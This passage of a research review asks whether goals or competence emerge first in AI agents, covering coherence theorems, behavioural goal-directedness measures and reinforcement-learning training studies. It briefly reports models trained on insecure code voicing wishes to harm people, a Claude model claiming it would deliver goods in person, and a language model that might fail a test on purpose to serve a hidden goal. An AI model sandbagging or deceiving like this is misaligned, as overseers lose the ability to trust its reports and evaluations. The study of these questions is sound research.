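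Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that the theorems exist. The best-known candidate, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent acts like an expected utility maximiser exactly when its preferences satisfy four conditions, but it contains nothing about dominated strategies. The argument therefore also needs to show that violating any of these conditions exposes an agent to losses. Thornley thinks this is false for completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.

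Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take the first if it gains a dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. A person with such a gap seems exploitable, because they might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. They can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they already turned down, which means keeping the album once they have given up the egg and the dollar. Thornley shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences don't form a cycle, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

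Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* describes an agent that avoids obvious losses without ranking all its options. Its policy is never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Within one series of trades, the agent behaves as if it had settled its preferences. One reader replied that Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness, the requirement that an agent rank all its options, and against other ways of building an exploitation argument. Still, the example shows that an agent can avoid obvious losses without ranking everything. A very capable system could keep some of its preferences unsettled indefinitely, and one rival theory predicts that smarter systems will be less coherent.

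### What competence at many goals requires

Some mathematical results show that broad competence requires knowledge, but not that it requires having a goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works.

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent receives a goal, which may consist of several sub-goals in order, such as reaching a room and then pressing a switch. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer.

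The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. With a δ of 0.2, it achieves every goal up to depth *n* at least 80% as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who knows how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probability *P* of any transition, with an error no larger than

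√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent with a maximum goal depth of 51. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect agent, the same bound requires a depth of 501. So even an unreliable agent must know its environment well if it can sometimes reach very long goals. Rare transitions are an exception, since an imperfect agent may know little about them.

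The proof recovers this knowledge from the agent's choices. As a simplified example, suppose that pulling a lever turns on a light 30% of the time. The agent must pull it 50 times, and can aim for the light to turn on either more than *k* times or at most *k* times. A competent agent will choose the first goal when *k* is 5 and the second when *k* is 30. It will switch when *k* is about 15, which is 30% of 50.

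Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on increasingly long records of random actions, which let the agents reach deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. Even so, the average error in the extracted model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment and to less general agents.

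The theorem shows that an agent can't become good at a wide range of goals that take many steps before it understands its environment. The reverse order is still possible, because an agent can know a lot about its environment and plan badly. The theorem doesn't apply to skills that only concern the next step. A second theorem shows that an agent can be perfect at those without its choices revealing anything about the environment's transition probabilities.

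In the proof, every goal comes from outside the agent, which has to be able to pursue all of them, so the proof doesn't imply that the agent has a goal of its own. An agent that always headed for the cheese, whatever goal it was given, would not meet the definition. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan. But an accurate world model is useful for any objective, as Richens and colleagues point out, so a system that acquired its own goal late would already know much of what it needed to pursue it.

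### Goals learned from characters

Language models get much of their knowledge from text, and a lot of text is about people who want things. The essay *Simulators* by janus (2022) and work by Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described language models as playing characters. Marks and colleagues have developed the idea into what they call the persona selection model. It suggests that a language model could have goals before it has the skill to achieve them:

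1. To predict text well, a model has to learn what the people and characters in it want.
2. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which then answers users.
3. The Assistant's intentions shape what the model does, even when the model lacks the ability to carry them out.
4. So goals can be in place before competence at achieving them.

Marks and colleagues quote a story continued by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had not yet been trained as an assistant. In the story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model had David write a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only in light of what he wants. They also mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer. It was playing someone eager to serve the customer, but it had no body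 and could not make the delivery.

The main doubt is whether an imitated goal counts as the model's own. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that its training encouraged this, and paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover. A goal that appears because someone has started a sentence about it isn't the model's own, just as a model role-playing a pirate doesn't itself want treasure.

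The Assistant is a better candidate because it appears by default. If it avoids helping with harmful requests across many kinds of conversation without being told to each time, it has a goal of its own in the sense used here, even if the goal began as imitation. Marks and colleagues report that some internal features are active when people in ordinary text are being secretive or sycophantic, and that strengthening these features makes the Assistant behave the same way. This is evidence of a mechanism behind the performance, but only for character traits, and a trait such as secrecy is not yet a goal.

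A character's goals may also be easy to replace. Models trained on examples of insecure computer code have expressed a wish to harm people, but this did not happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by noting that someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, whereas someone who does so on request is only being helpful. If they are right, later training can change a capable model's aims without teaching it much that is new.

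It is also unclear whether the system has goals other than the Assistant's. On one view that Marks and colleagues discuss, the underlying network is like a simulation engine, with no aims beyond producing a plausible character. On another, the network has its own agency and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* leaves open whether later training adds goals beyond those of the character, and raises the worry that longer, more intensive training will make models less like characters. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen describes giving up the belief that a lightly trained simulator would probably stay safe. Gillen now thinks useful superhuman abilities require a system to model why certain actions lead to certain outcomes, which is already a form of goal-directedness.

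Pretraining teaches a model skills at the same time as it teaches it to imitate characters. For example, predicting a worked answer to 347 × 28 takes some ability to multiply. The argument that goals come first is therefore much more plausible for skills that text alone teaches badly, such as using tools and recovering from mistakes over hundreds of steps, than for competence in general.

### What the arguments predict

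Each argument leads to a different prediction, and some lead to no prediction for one of the time axes. The entries for a single task are slight extensions of the arguments, since most were not made with that axis in mind.

| Argument | During training | Across scale | Within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks require steering | Persistence rises with success at long tasks | Models that complete longer tasks are more persistent | Successful agents return to the goal after each surprise |
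| Two-stage account | Skill at assigned tasks comes before unified own goals | Unified own goals appear only in very capable models | An agent seeks resources before it questions its aims |
| Exploitation argument | Costly inconsistencies fade | Preferences become more consistent with capability | An agent avoids trades that undo its earlier ones |
| Imitation | A character's aims appear before skill at acting on them | Weaker models have suitable aims but execute them badly | The aim is present at once, and mistakes are mostly in execution |
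| World-model theorem | Knowledge must accompany skill at many long goals | Models that reach longer goals know their environment better | No prediction |

Finding that more successful agents are more persistent would not by itself confirm Soares's argument, because giving up is one way to fail, so persistence and success would be correlated anyway. A better test would put unexpected obstacles in the way of agents that already do well on predictable tasks. If many of them stopped pursuing the goal, competence at predictable tasks would have come before wanting.

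The two-stage account and the argument from imitation differ most clearly in their predictions about early checkpoints. If a language model favoured the same outcomes across unrelated situations, without instructions and before any training as an agent, that would count against the two-stage account, particularly if the model had not yet learned that it was an AI system in training. If its aims instead changed with every prompt and became stable only after it was highly skilled, imitating characters would have given it little more than a set of possible goals.

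## Can behaviour alone separate an agent's goal from its skill?

To test these predictions, researchers would have to score an agent's goal-directedness at successive training checkpoints and see whether the score rises before the agent's skill does. Three early proposals for such a score rely almost entirely on the agent's behaviour, and later work builds on them. With all three, it is hard to tell weak goal-directedness from a lack of skill.

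### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. It compares two explanations of a system's sequence of moves. Either the system is a device, which reacts to its surroundings by a rule such as "turn right at a wall", or it is an agent trying to get somewhere.

1. List the possible devices, work out how probable each one makes the observed moves, and take a weighted average. Call it *M*<sub>device</sub>.
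2. List the possible goals and find the best moves for each. Assume that an agent with that goal takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Average over every error rate ε from 0 to 1, then over the goals. Call the result *M*<sub>agent</sub>.
3. Treat the two explanations as equally likely beforehand and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | moves) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

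Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they steered around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, the only goals they considered. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable. On another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The agent explanation was still nearly 100,000 times as probable, because a simple reactive rule would hardly ever have reached the balloon.

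This measure therefore tolerates clumsiness, but ε covers every departure from the best route, whatever its cause. An agent that pursues one goal steadily but often makes mistakes can have the same ε as a skilled agent that keeps losing interest in its goal. When the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to another, the device explanation was rated more probable until Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals.

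The result also depends on how many choices are recorded. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among four moves and picks the best one 55% of the time. After 20 choices, the formula gives a goal-seeker with an unknown error rate about 16 times the probability of a system that guesses at random. After 100 choices, the ratio is nearly 90 million. A researcher who dates a goal to the first checkpoint where the probability of goal-seeking exceeds 95% could therefore get an earlier date by recording more moves.

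### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a noisy optimiser predicts an agent's actions than a uniform guess does. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, takes four steps for a single choice:

1. Pick a utility function *U*, such as 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it.
2. Construct a family of noisy optimisers. Each picks action *a* with a probability proportional to e<sup>β*U*(*a*)</sup>. When β is 0, the optimiser guesses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. For any given average utility, these are the most random choosers possible, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to.
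3. Find the β that best predicts what the agent does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess among the *n* actions.

MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[ ln π<sub>β</sub>(*a*) − ln(1/*n*) ]

Here π<sub>β</sub>(*a*) is the probability that the noisy optimiser assigns to the agent's action, and E is the average over the agent's actual choices. In a longer task, the score is the sum over all the decisions.

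Suppose there are four moves and only one is right. If the agent picks the right move with probability *p*, the best-fitting optimiser does so too, and it gives each wrong move a probability of (1 − *p*)/3. The score becomes

MEG = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/3) + ln 4

An agent that makes the right move every time scores ln 4, or about 1.39. An agent that always aims for the right move but hits it 55% of the time scores −0.329 − 0.854 + 1.386, or about 0.20.

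Another agent might never slip but aim for the right move only 40% of the time. Otherwise it picks any of the four moves at random, which makes it right another 15% of the time. It also ends up at 55% and scores 0.20, so these results can't distinguish low skill from a weak goal.

This matters a great deal for dating goals during training. Imagine that the clumsy agent has been fully committed from the start, and that all it learns is to slip less often:

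| How often the agent picks the right move | MEG |
|---|---|
| 25% (no better than guessing) | 0 |
| 40% | 0.05 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.45 |
| 85% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 1.39 |

Anyone who plotted these scores would conclude that the goal emerged gradually, although it never changed. They might even conclude that it emerged after the skill, because at 70% the agent has made 60% of the possible improvement over guessing but scores only about a third of the maximum.

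MacDermott and colleagues found the same dependence in a small grid world with a cliff and a gusty wind. As they made an agent's moves more random, its MEG score fell towards zero. Their family of optimisers includes every level of competence, so an agent need not be perfect to count as goal-directed. But MEG measures the evidence that an agent is goal-directed, and noisy behaviour provides less evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such behavioural measures conflate aiming at a goal with being able to reach it.

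Task difficulty also affects the score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, agents that played perfectly scored lower, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. An agent that always avoids the right move scores ln(4/3), or about 0.29, which is more than the committed but clumsy agent scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases.

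The agent's mistakes contain some information that the basic score ignores. A second version of MEG searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. Suppose 45% of the agent's choices are wrong, and all of these are the same move, towards a ball. A utility function that assigns slightly more value to the cheese than to the ball predicts this well, and the score rises to 0.70. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the score stays at 0.20. The difference could distinguish a poor navigator from an agent with two aims, but only if poor navigators make scattered mistakes. A navigator that always slipped to the left would seem to like whatever was there, just as the bird of prey that always misses slightly seems to want wounded prey.

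The class of utility functions must also exclude any that assign utility to the actions themselves. Otherwise any agent that acts predictably, such as Grace's twitching creature, would get the top score. This is why MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model against the text it outputs.

### Policies that suit many goals

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) define goal-directedness without specifying a particular goal. They consider a policy goal-directed if it is near-optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which reward only a few states. A sparse reward roughly represents a simple goal, such as reaching the cheese. A reward function with a separate value for every state can make much odder behaviour optimal.

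They compare two ways of producing a policy π. One is to draw a reward function at random and find a near-optimal policy for it. The other is to draw a policy at random from all possible policies. The score is

*G*(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy)

With 10 states and four actions, there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, deterministic policies. A policy that is the optimal one for 1 in 1,000 random reward functions would score about 1,050.

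Nobody can compute this directly for a realistic environment, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on examples of both kinds. If the classifier gives a probability *q* that a policy came from a reward function, then *G* = *q*/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.9 gives *G* = 9.

In randomly generated environments with 10 states, the most useful feature was whether a policy left the agent stuck in one state. Policies made for a reward did this less often. In a harder test, Xu and Rivera used a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. They then changed 70 to 80 actions in each of several policies trained on the normal taxi job so that the taxi would get stuck in loops, but the classifiers' scores stayed about the same. A measure that can't detect this change is probably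 responding to something other than the pursuit of a goal. Xu and Rivera call their taxi results inconclusive.

They also worry that a classifier could learn to recognise how much training a policy has had. Such a classifier couldn't show when a goal emerges, because training increases from checkpoint to checkpoint whether or not a goal is forming. And because a policy must be near-optimal to count as goal-directed, an unskilled agent with a clear goal could score close to zero.

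### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

A perfect score for one goal would not show that the agent has that goal rather than another. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, call this the identifiability problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) notes that several reward functions often fit the behaviour equally well, even with infinite data.

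Some of this ambiguity is trivial, since doubling every reward changes no choices. A less obvious kind comes from side payments. Let Φ be any number attached to each state, and let γ, the discount factor, be the weight of a reward one step later. Then an agent with reward *r* behaves exactly like one with reward

*r*′ = *r* + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

A mouse might care only about cheese, or it might also enjoy every step towards the cheese and dislike every step away. Leaving discounting aside, the extra pleasures and pains cancel out over any detour, so both mice take the same route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, for a noisy optimiser in a known environment, this is the only ambiguity about the agent's rewards. It still allows very uninformative goals. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete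 Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of an agent's own policy is always a reward function that reproduces its behaviour. If an agent turns left 80% of the time, one can say that it gets a reward of ln 0.8 for turning left.

Observing an agent in more than one environment can help separate its goal from its skill. A mouse that likes turning right for its own sake will keep doing so after someone rebuilds the maze, while a mouse that wants cheese will not. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses a result from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that, under certain conditions, an agent's optimal behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant. A flawless agent's goal can be harder to infer than a noisy agent's. *Identifiability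 and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that an agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others.

These results assume that the observer already knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, or in other words how skilled it is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which converts the reward function into a policy, so that π = *p*(*R*). The planner contains all the agent's abilities and biases. An agent that always reaches the cheese then has at least three descriptions:

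- It wants cheese and plans perfectly.
- It hates cheese and plans perfectly badly, so that it always does what it likes least.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

All three descriptions predict the same moves in every maze, so watching the agent in more mazes can't decide between them. Preferring the simplest description doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a cheese-hating bungler takes barely more words to describe than a competent cheese-lover, because one only has to reverse both the goal and the skill, and that the routine may be simpler still. They conclude that observers must assume something about the agent's rationality or goals that they can't learn from watching it.

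Their paper is about inferring what humans want. People who train AI systems have more evidence because they know what they rewarded. It would be very strange if rewarding an agent for reaching cheese produced one that hated cheese and reached it only because it was perfectly bad at avoiding it. Milder versions of the problem, like the bird of prey example, are more realistic.

### What an agent will do somewhere new

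An observer who knew an agent's goal and knew it was competent could still fail to predict its choices, because those also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on how well an agent's choices can be predicted from its past behaviour. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility under an internal world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment.

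Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training environment, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure, and A works for all of these patients and B for half. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug puts every patient at that level. A may not be the better choice there, because most of the new patients would normally have been at a different level, and the training data don't show how such people respond once the drug has changed it. The AI could believe that A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%, or that A works for 40% and B for 80%. Both beliefs fit everything that happened in training, so nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

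Observers can rule out B only if A's worst case beats B's best case. When the AI has no other information about the patient, the condition is

P<sub>A</sub>(*z*) × E<sub>A</sub>[*Y* | *z*] > P<sub>B</sub>(*z*) × E<sub>B</sub>[*Y* | *z*] + 1 − P<sub>B</sub>(*z*)

Here *z* is the situation that the new environment imposes, P(*z*) is how often it came up in training under each treatment, and E[*Y* | *z*] is the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The left side counts every unseen case as a failure for A, and the right side counts each one as a success for B. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so B remains possible. If 90% of the training patients had been at that level, the two sides would be 0.9 and 0.55, and observers could rule B out.

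Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent learns that something has changed but nobody knows how, its past behaviour can't rule out any decision. The same is true if the agent pursues a proxy goal whose connection to the intended one is unknown. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, as does knowing that the proxy and the intended goal usually agree.

Half-trained agents are even less predictable, because their internal models are often wrong about the training environment too. Bellot and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour can be predicted less precisely when its beliefs may contain errors. Behaviour is therefore least informative at the early checkpoints, where we are trying to learn whether goals or competence came first. But the theorems only limit predictions about environments people haven't tried, so a tester can still put the agent in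 the new clinic, in simulation, and see which treatment it picks.

### What to hold fixed when dating a goal

Skill is the most important thing to control for, and testers need to estimate it separately at every checkpoint. Suppose an agent choosing among four moves makes the move it intends 55% of the time. The highest MEG it could reach is 0.20, so a score of 0.20 is 100% of its ceiling. An agent that always makes the intended move has a ceiling of 1.39, so the same score is only 15% of its ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling therefore distinguishes two agents with identical raw scores. Everitt and colleagues make a similar adjustment for language models.

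Tasks should be equally hard at every checkpoint. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on navigating grids. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls, but its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. Testers can use transformations like these to create new tasks of the same difficulty.

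Testers also need to include rival goals. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some grids that had no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. A success rate of 98.9% would not have shown this on its own. The moves towards the key suggest that some errors came from a competing attraction rather than poor navigation.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. Testers can avoid this by placing every checkpoint in the same fixed set of positions. To check that a score reflects more than the amount of training, they could compare the agent with others trained for just as long on rewards that kept changing.

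To estimate skill separately, we still have to assume that the agent is trying during the skill test, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe. This is reasonable for a small maze agent when the cheese is the only object in the room. It is less safe for a capable language model. Arghal and colleagues point out that such a model might fail a test on purpose if failing served a hidden goal.

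## Which appears first when a reinforcement learning agent is trained?

Small agents in games and mazes are well suited to testing whether goal-directedness or competence appears first, because researchers can save a checkpoint at any point in training and these agents have no incentive to hide what they can do. Three teams have followed such agents through training, so "first" here means earlier in training. The teams looked for different signs of a goal, and their results don't all support the same order.

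### A robot arm with one goal and no reward

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave a simulated robot arm a single observation of the outcome they wanted, such as a green block lying in the left-hand bin. The arm got no reward, even for success, no demonstrations to copy, and no easier goals chosen by a human. Its other tasks were to put a lid on a box and a peg in a hole. A fourth task, without the arm, was to steer a point through a spiral maze.

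A policy that moved at random never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each of the arm tasks or 400,000 attempts at the maze. The trained agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 11,724 in the maze and 15,895 with the peg.

The agents had learned a good deal by then. In all three arm tasks, the saved checkpoints show the agent moving its hand to different places, then nudging and sliding the object, and finally picking it up and carrying it. Some of its early behaviour had no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over and pushing the block far away in a random direction.

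The method is called contrastive reinforcement learning, and it works roughly like this:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores what it did and what happened afterwards.
2. One network turns each combination of a situation *s* and an action *a* into a list of numbers, φ(*s*, *a*). Another turns each situation the agent might end up in into a list of the same length, ψ.
3. Training adjusts both networks so that the two lists match well if the second situation really did follow the action, and badly if the program paired them at random.
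4. The policy learns to choose actions whose list matches the list for the goal, ψ(*g*).

To measure a match, the program multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In a well-trained network this score has a definite meaning:

φ(*s*, *a*) · ψ(*g*) = ln *p*(*g* | *s*, *a*) − ln *p*(*g*)

Here *p*(*g* | *s*, *a*) is how likely the agent is to be at the goal later if it takes action *a* in state *s*, with the near future counting for more, and *p*(*g*) is how common the goal is in its experience overall. An action that makes the goal four times as likely as usual scores ln 4, or about 1.39, and one that leaves the goal as likely as usual scores 0.

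Before its first success, the agent has no experience of the goal, so its scores are guesses. Liu and colleagues therefore expected it to explore badly, but it did much better than a version that practised on human-chosen goals ranging from easy to hard, and better than a standard algorithm that received a detailed reward for getting closer to the goal.

However, the designers built the goal in. The rule for choosing actions contains ψ(*g*) from the start, so by a structural definition the agent has an internal target before it has any skill. Because the designers assigned this target, the experiment can't show when training would give an agent a goal of its own. It does show that a goal can help an agent that is still very bad at reaching it, since agents that always aimed at the hard goal while exploring became competent sooner.

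A behavioural measure would give a different date. Late in training, after it had learned the basic skills, the agent learned to bend down and pick up a peg it had dropped. Soares calls this kind of persistence wanting. But picking up a dropped peg is difficult, so an agent that leaves the peg on the table early in training may simply lack the skill to pick it up.

### What the agent was steering towards

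Liu and colleagues could not explain why their method worked. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that is also relevant to what the agent was aiming at. They assume that the list for an action equals the average of the lists for the situations that follow it. Under this assumption, they prove that the policy behaves as if it were rewarded for visiting any situation that resembles the goal, with resemblance measured by ψ(*s*) · ψ(*g*).

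At the start of training, all the lists are nearly identical, so every place resembles the goal. As the agent visits an area, the networks learn to tell its places apart. What those places have in common doesn't help with this, so training removes it from their lists, including the part they share with the goal. The area stops resembling the goal, and unvisited areas become more attractive by comparison. Once the agent reaches the real goal, the situations along the successful route come to resemble the goal more, and the agent takes that route again.

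Bastankhah and colleagues checked this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. They stored the lists in a simple table, without a neural network. Before the agent solved the puzzle, the positions it had visited most often were the least similar to the goal. After it solved the puzzle, the relationship reversed. When they replaced the lists with one stored number for each pair of positions, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience, so the lists are important to the effect.

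The researchers also interfered with agents in mazes, starting the agent closer to the goal than usual at several checkpoints. The agent went to the nearest area that resembled the goal according to its own lists, even when a shorter path led to the real goal. In a maze with four rooms, they gave a patch of floor the same list as the goal. The agent visited that room far more often, and frequently detoured through the patch on runs that ended at the real goal.

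An agent that starts near the goal needs little navigational skill to reach it, so if it still goes somewhere else, it seems to have a different goal. It could also have the right goal but be wrong about where it is, like someone who searches the kitchen for keys that are in the hall. Bastankhah and colleagues themselves describe the resemblance scores as the agent's beliefs about where the goal is. We could ask a person about beliefs and desires separately, but in this agent the same scores represent both, so whether we say it has the wrong goal or a wrong belief about the goal's location is partly a choice of words.

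The agent certainly had something to guide its actions from the beginning, but it took thousands of attempts for this to correspond to the place its designers meant. Bastankhah and colleagues showed the difference by giving the simplified agent a random list that matched no place in the maze, and it still explored one room after another.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Most reinforcement learning agents have no goal written into the rule that chooses their actions, so any goal they have must come from training with a reward. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent of this kind that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. The agent is "model-free",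 meaning nobody gave it a simulation of the game or a procedure for looking ahead.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about every square of the grid: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". They scored the probes with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A probe reading the network's middle layer scored above 0.91 for each of the four push directions. A probe given only the same square of the game board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. The network therefore holds information about its own future moves that the square itself does not contain.

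Across the whole grid, the answers look like a plan, with arrows running from boxes to targets. To test whether the agent uses it, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes. They altered the activations to mark the short path as "never" and the start of the long path as the way to go. The agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size had this effect about 30% of the time. Altering the planned route of a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases.

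The agent also did better when Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of a level while its network kept running. Its plan became more accurate, and it solved levels it would otherwise have failed. In one set of levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without standing still when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three steps of standing still to do so when it was 14 squares long. This would be expected if the plan grows backwards from the far end and has to reach the entrance before the agent makes its first push.

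To see when all this developed, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every million moves for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million moves of training. They took two measurements at each one:

- They trained new probes and scored how well these could read the agent's plan. The probes had to be new because the agent's behaviour, which they predict, changes during training.
- They counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve with five thinking steps but not without them.

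The plans became more readable in all three layers of the network as the agent came to gain more from thinking time. Checkpoints whose plans improved more while the agent stood still also gained more from thinking time. Most of the improvement in the plans came early, but they were still somewhat less readable after 50 million moves than at the end of training.

This is good evidence that the agent improves its plans when it has time to think, but weaker evidence about whether goal-directedness or competence appears first. Many things improve over the first 50 million moves, and two of them can be strongly correlated even if one is always slightly ahead. The probe scores also depend on how regular the agent's behaviour is, so an agent that wanders unpredictably early in training will get low scores even if it has the beginnings of a plan.

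The benefit from thinking time isn't a direct measure of competence either. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and found that the benefit emerged within the first 70 million steps. After that it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, probably because the agent had learned to solve more of the medium levels without extra thinking time. Anyone who measured skill by the benefit on medium levels would wrongly conclude that the agent was getting worse.

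### A plan is not yet a goal

A plan is a sequence of future actions, and a goal is the outcome those actions are meant to achieve. Some systems have one without the other. A heat-seeking missile pursues a target without planning several moves ahead, and a route-finding program plans a route to whatever destination a user enters. So knowing exactly when planning emerged in the Sokoban agent would not show when the agent acquired a goal.

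The best evidence that the trained agent's plans serve a particular outcome comes from unusual levels. Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, so the network could see the boxes and targets but couldn't move anything. It still formed plans that connected boxes to targets, though it sometimes dropped them later. It also did this on boards with five or six boxes, and when a new wall blocked a planned route, it found another. These results fit the goal of getting boxes onto targets. But the tests used the fully trained agent, so they don't show when that goal emerged.

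The internal structure of a trained Sokoban network suggests a way to tell when its planning emerged. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how one such network makes its plans, and reports similar parts in four others. One set of weights detects boxes and targets and starts short stretches of path next to them. Another set extends these stretches square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets an alternative develop.

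Arguably, the weights that start paths at the targets contain most of the goal, while the weights that extend and prune the paths contain most of the skill. Researchers could look for both sets in a series of checkpoints. If the network began marking targets as endpoints for paths long before it could extend a path around a corner, the goal would have come first. The division is imperfect, since a path that starts at a target is also part of a method for reaching it.

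There is also some doubt about how much the agent deliberates. Bush and colleagues think it compares plans by their predicted consequences, because it drops routes that turn out to be blocked and reassigns a box when two are heading for the same target. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that their network holds several complete plans and picks the one with the highest value. They found none, but they have low confidence in this result. The question matters because a network that repairs a single plan until nothing blocks it might not be an optimiser in the sense of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, even if it reliably gets boxes onto targets.

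### A mouse that learns in jumps

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed an agent's behaviour through training. The agent is a mouse in an 11-by-11 grid with walls only around the edge. It gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward shrinks with every move. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the other 60%.

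The mouse did not improve smoothly. Its behaviour stayed almost constant for long periods and then changed abruptly. A typical run had three phases after the initial random wandering:

1. The mouse moves up half the time and left half the time, wherever it is and wherever the cheese is.
2. It takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, and chooses one that passes through the cheese if there is one.
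3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese.

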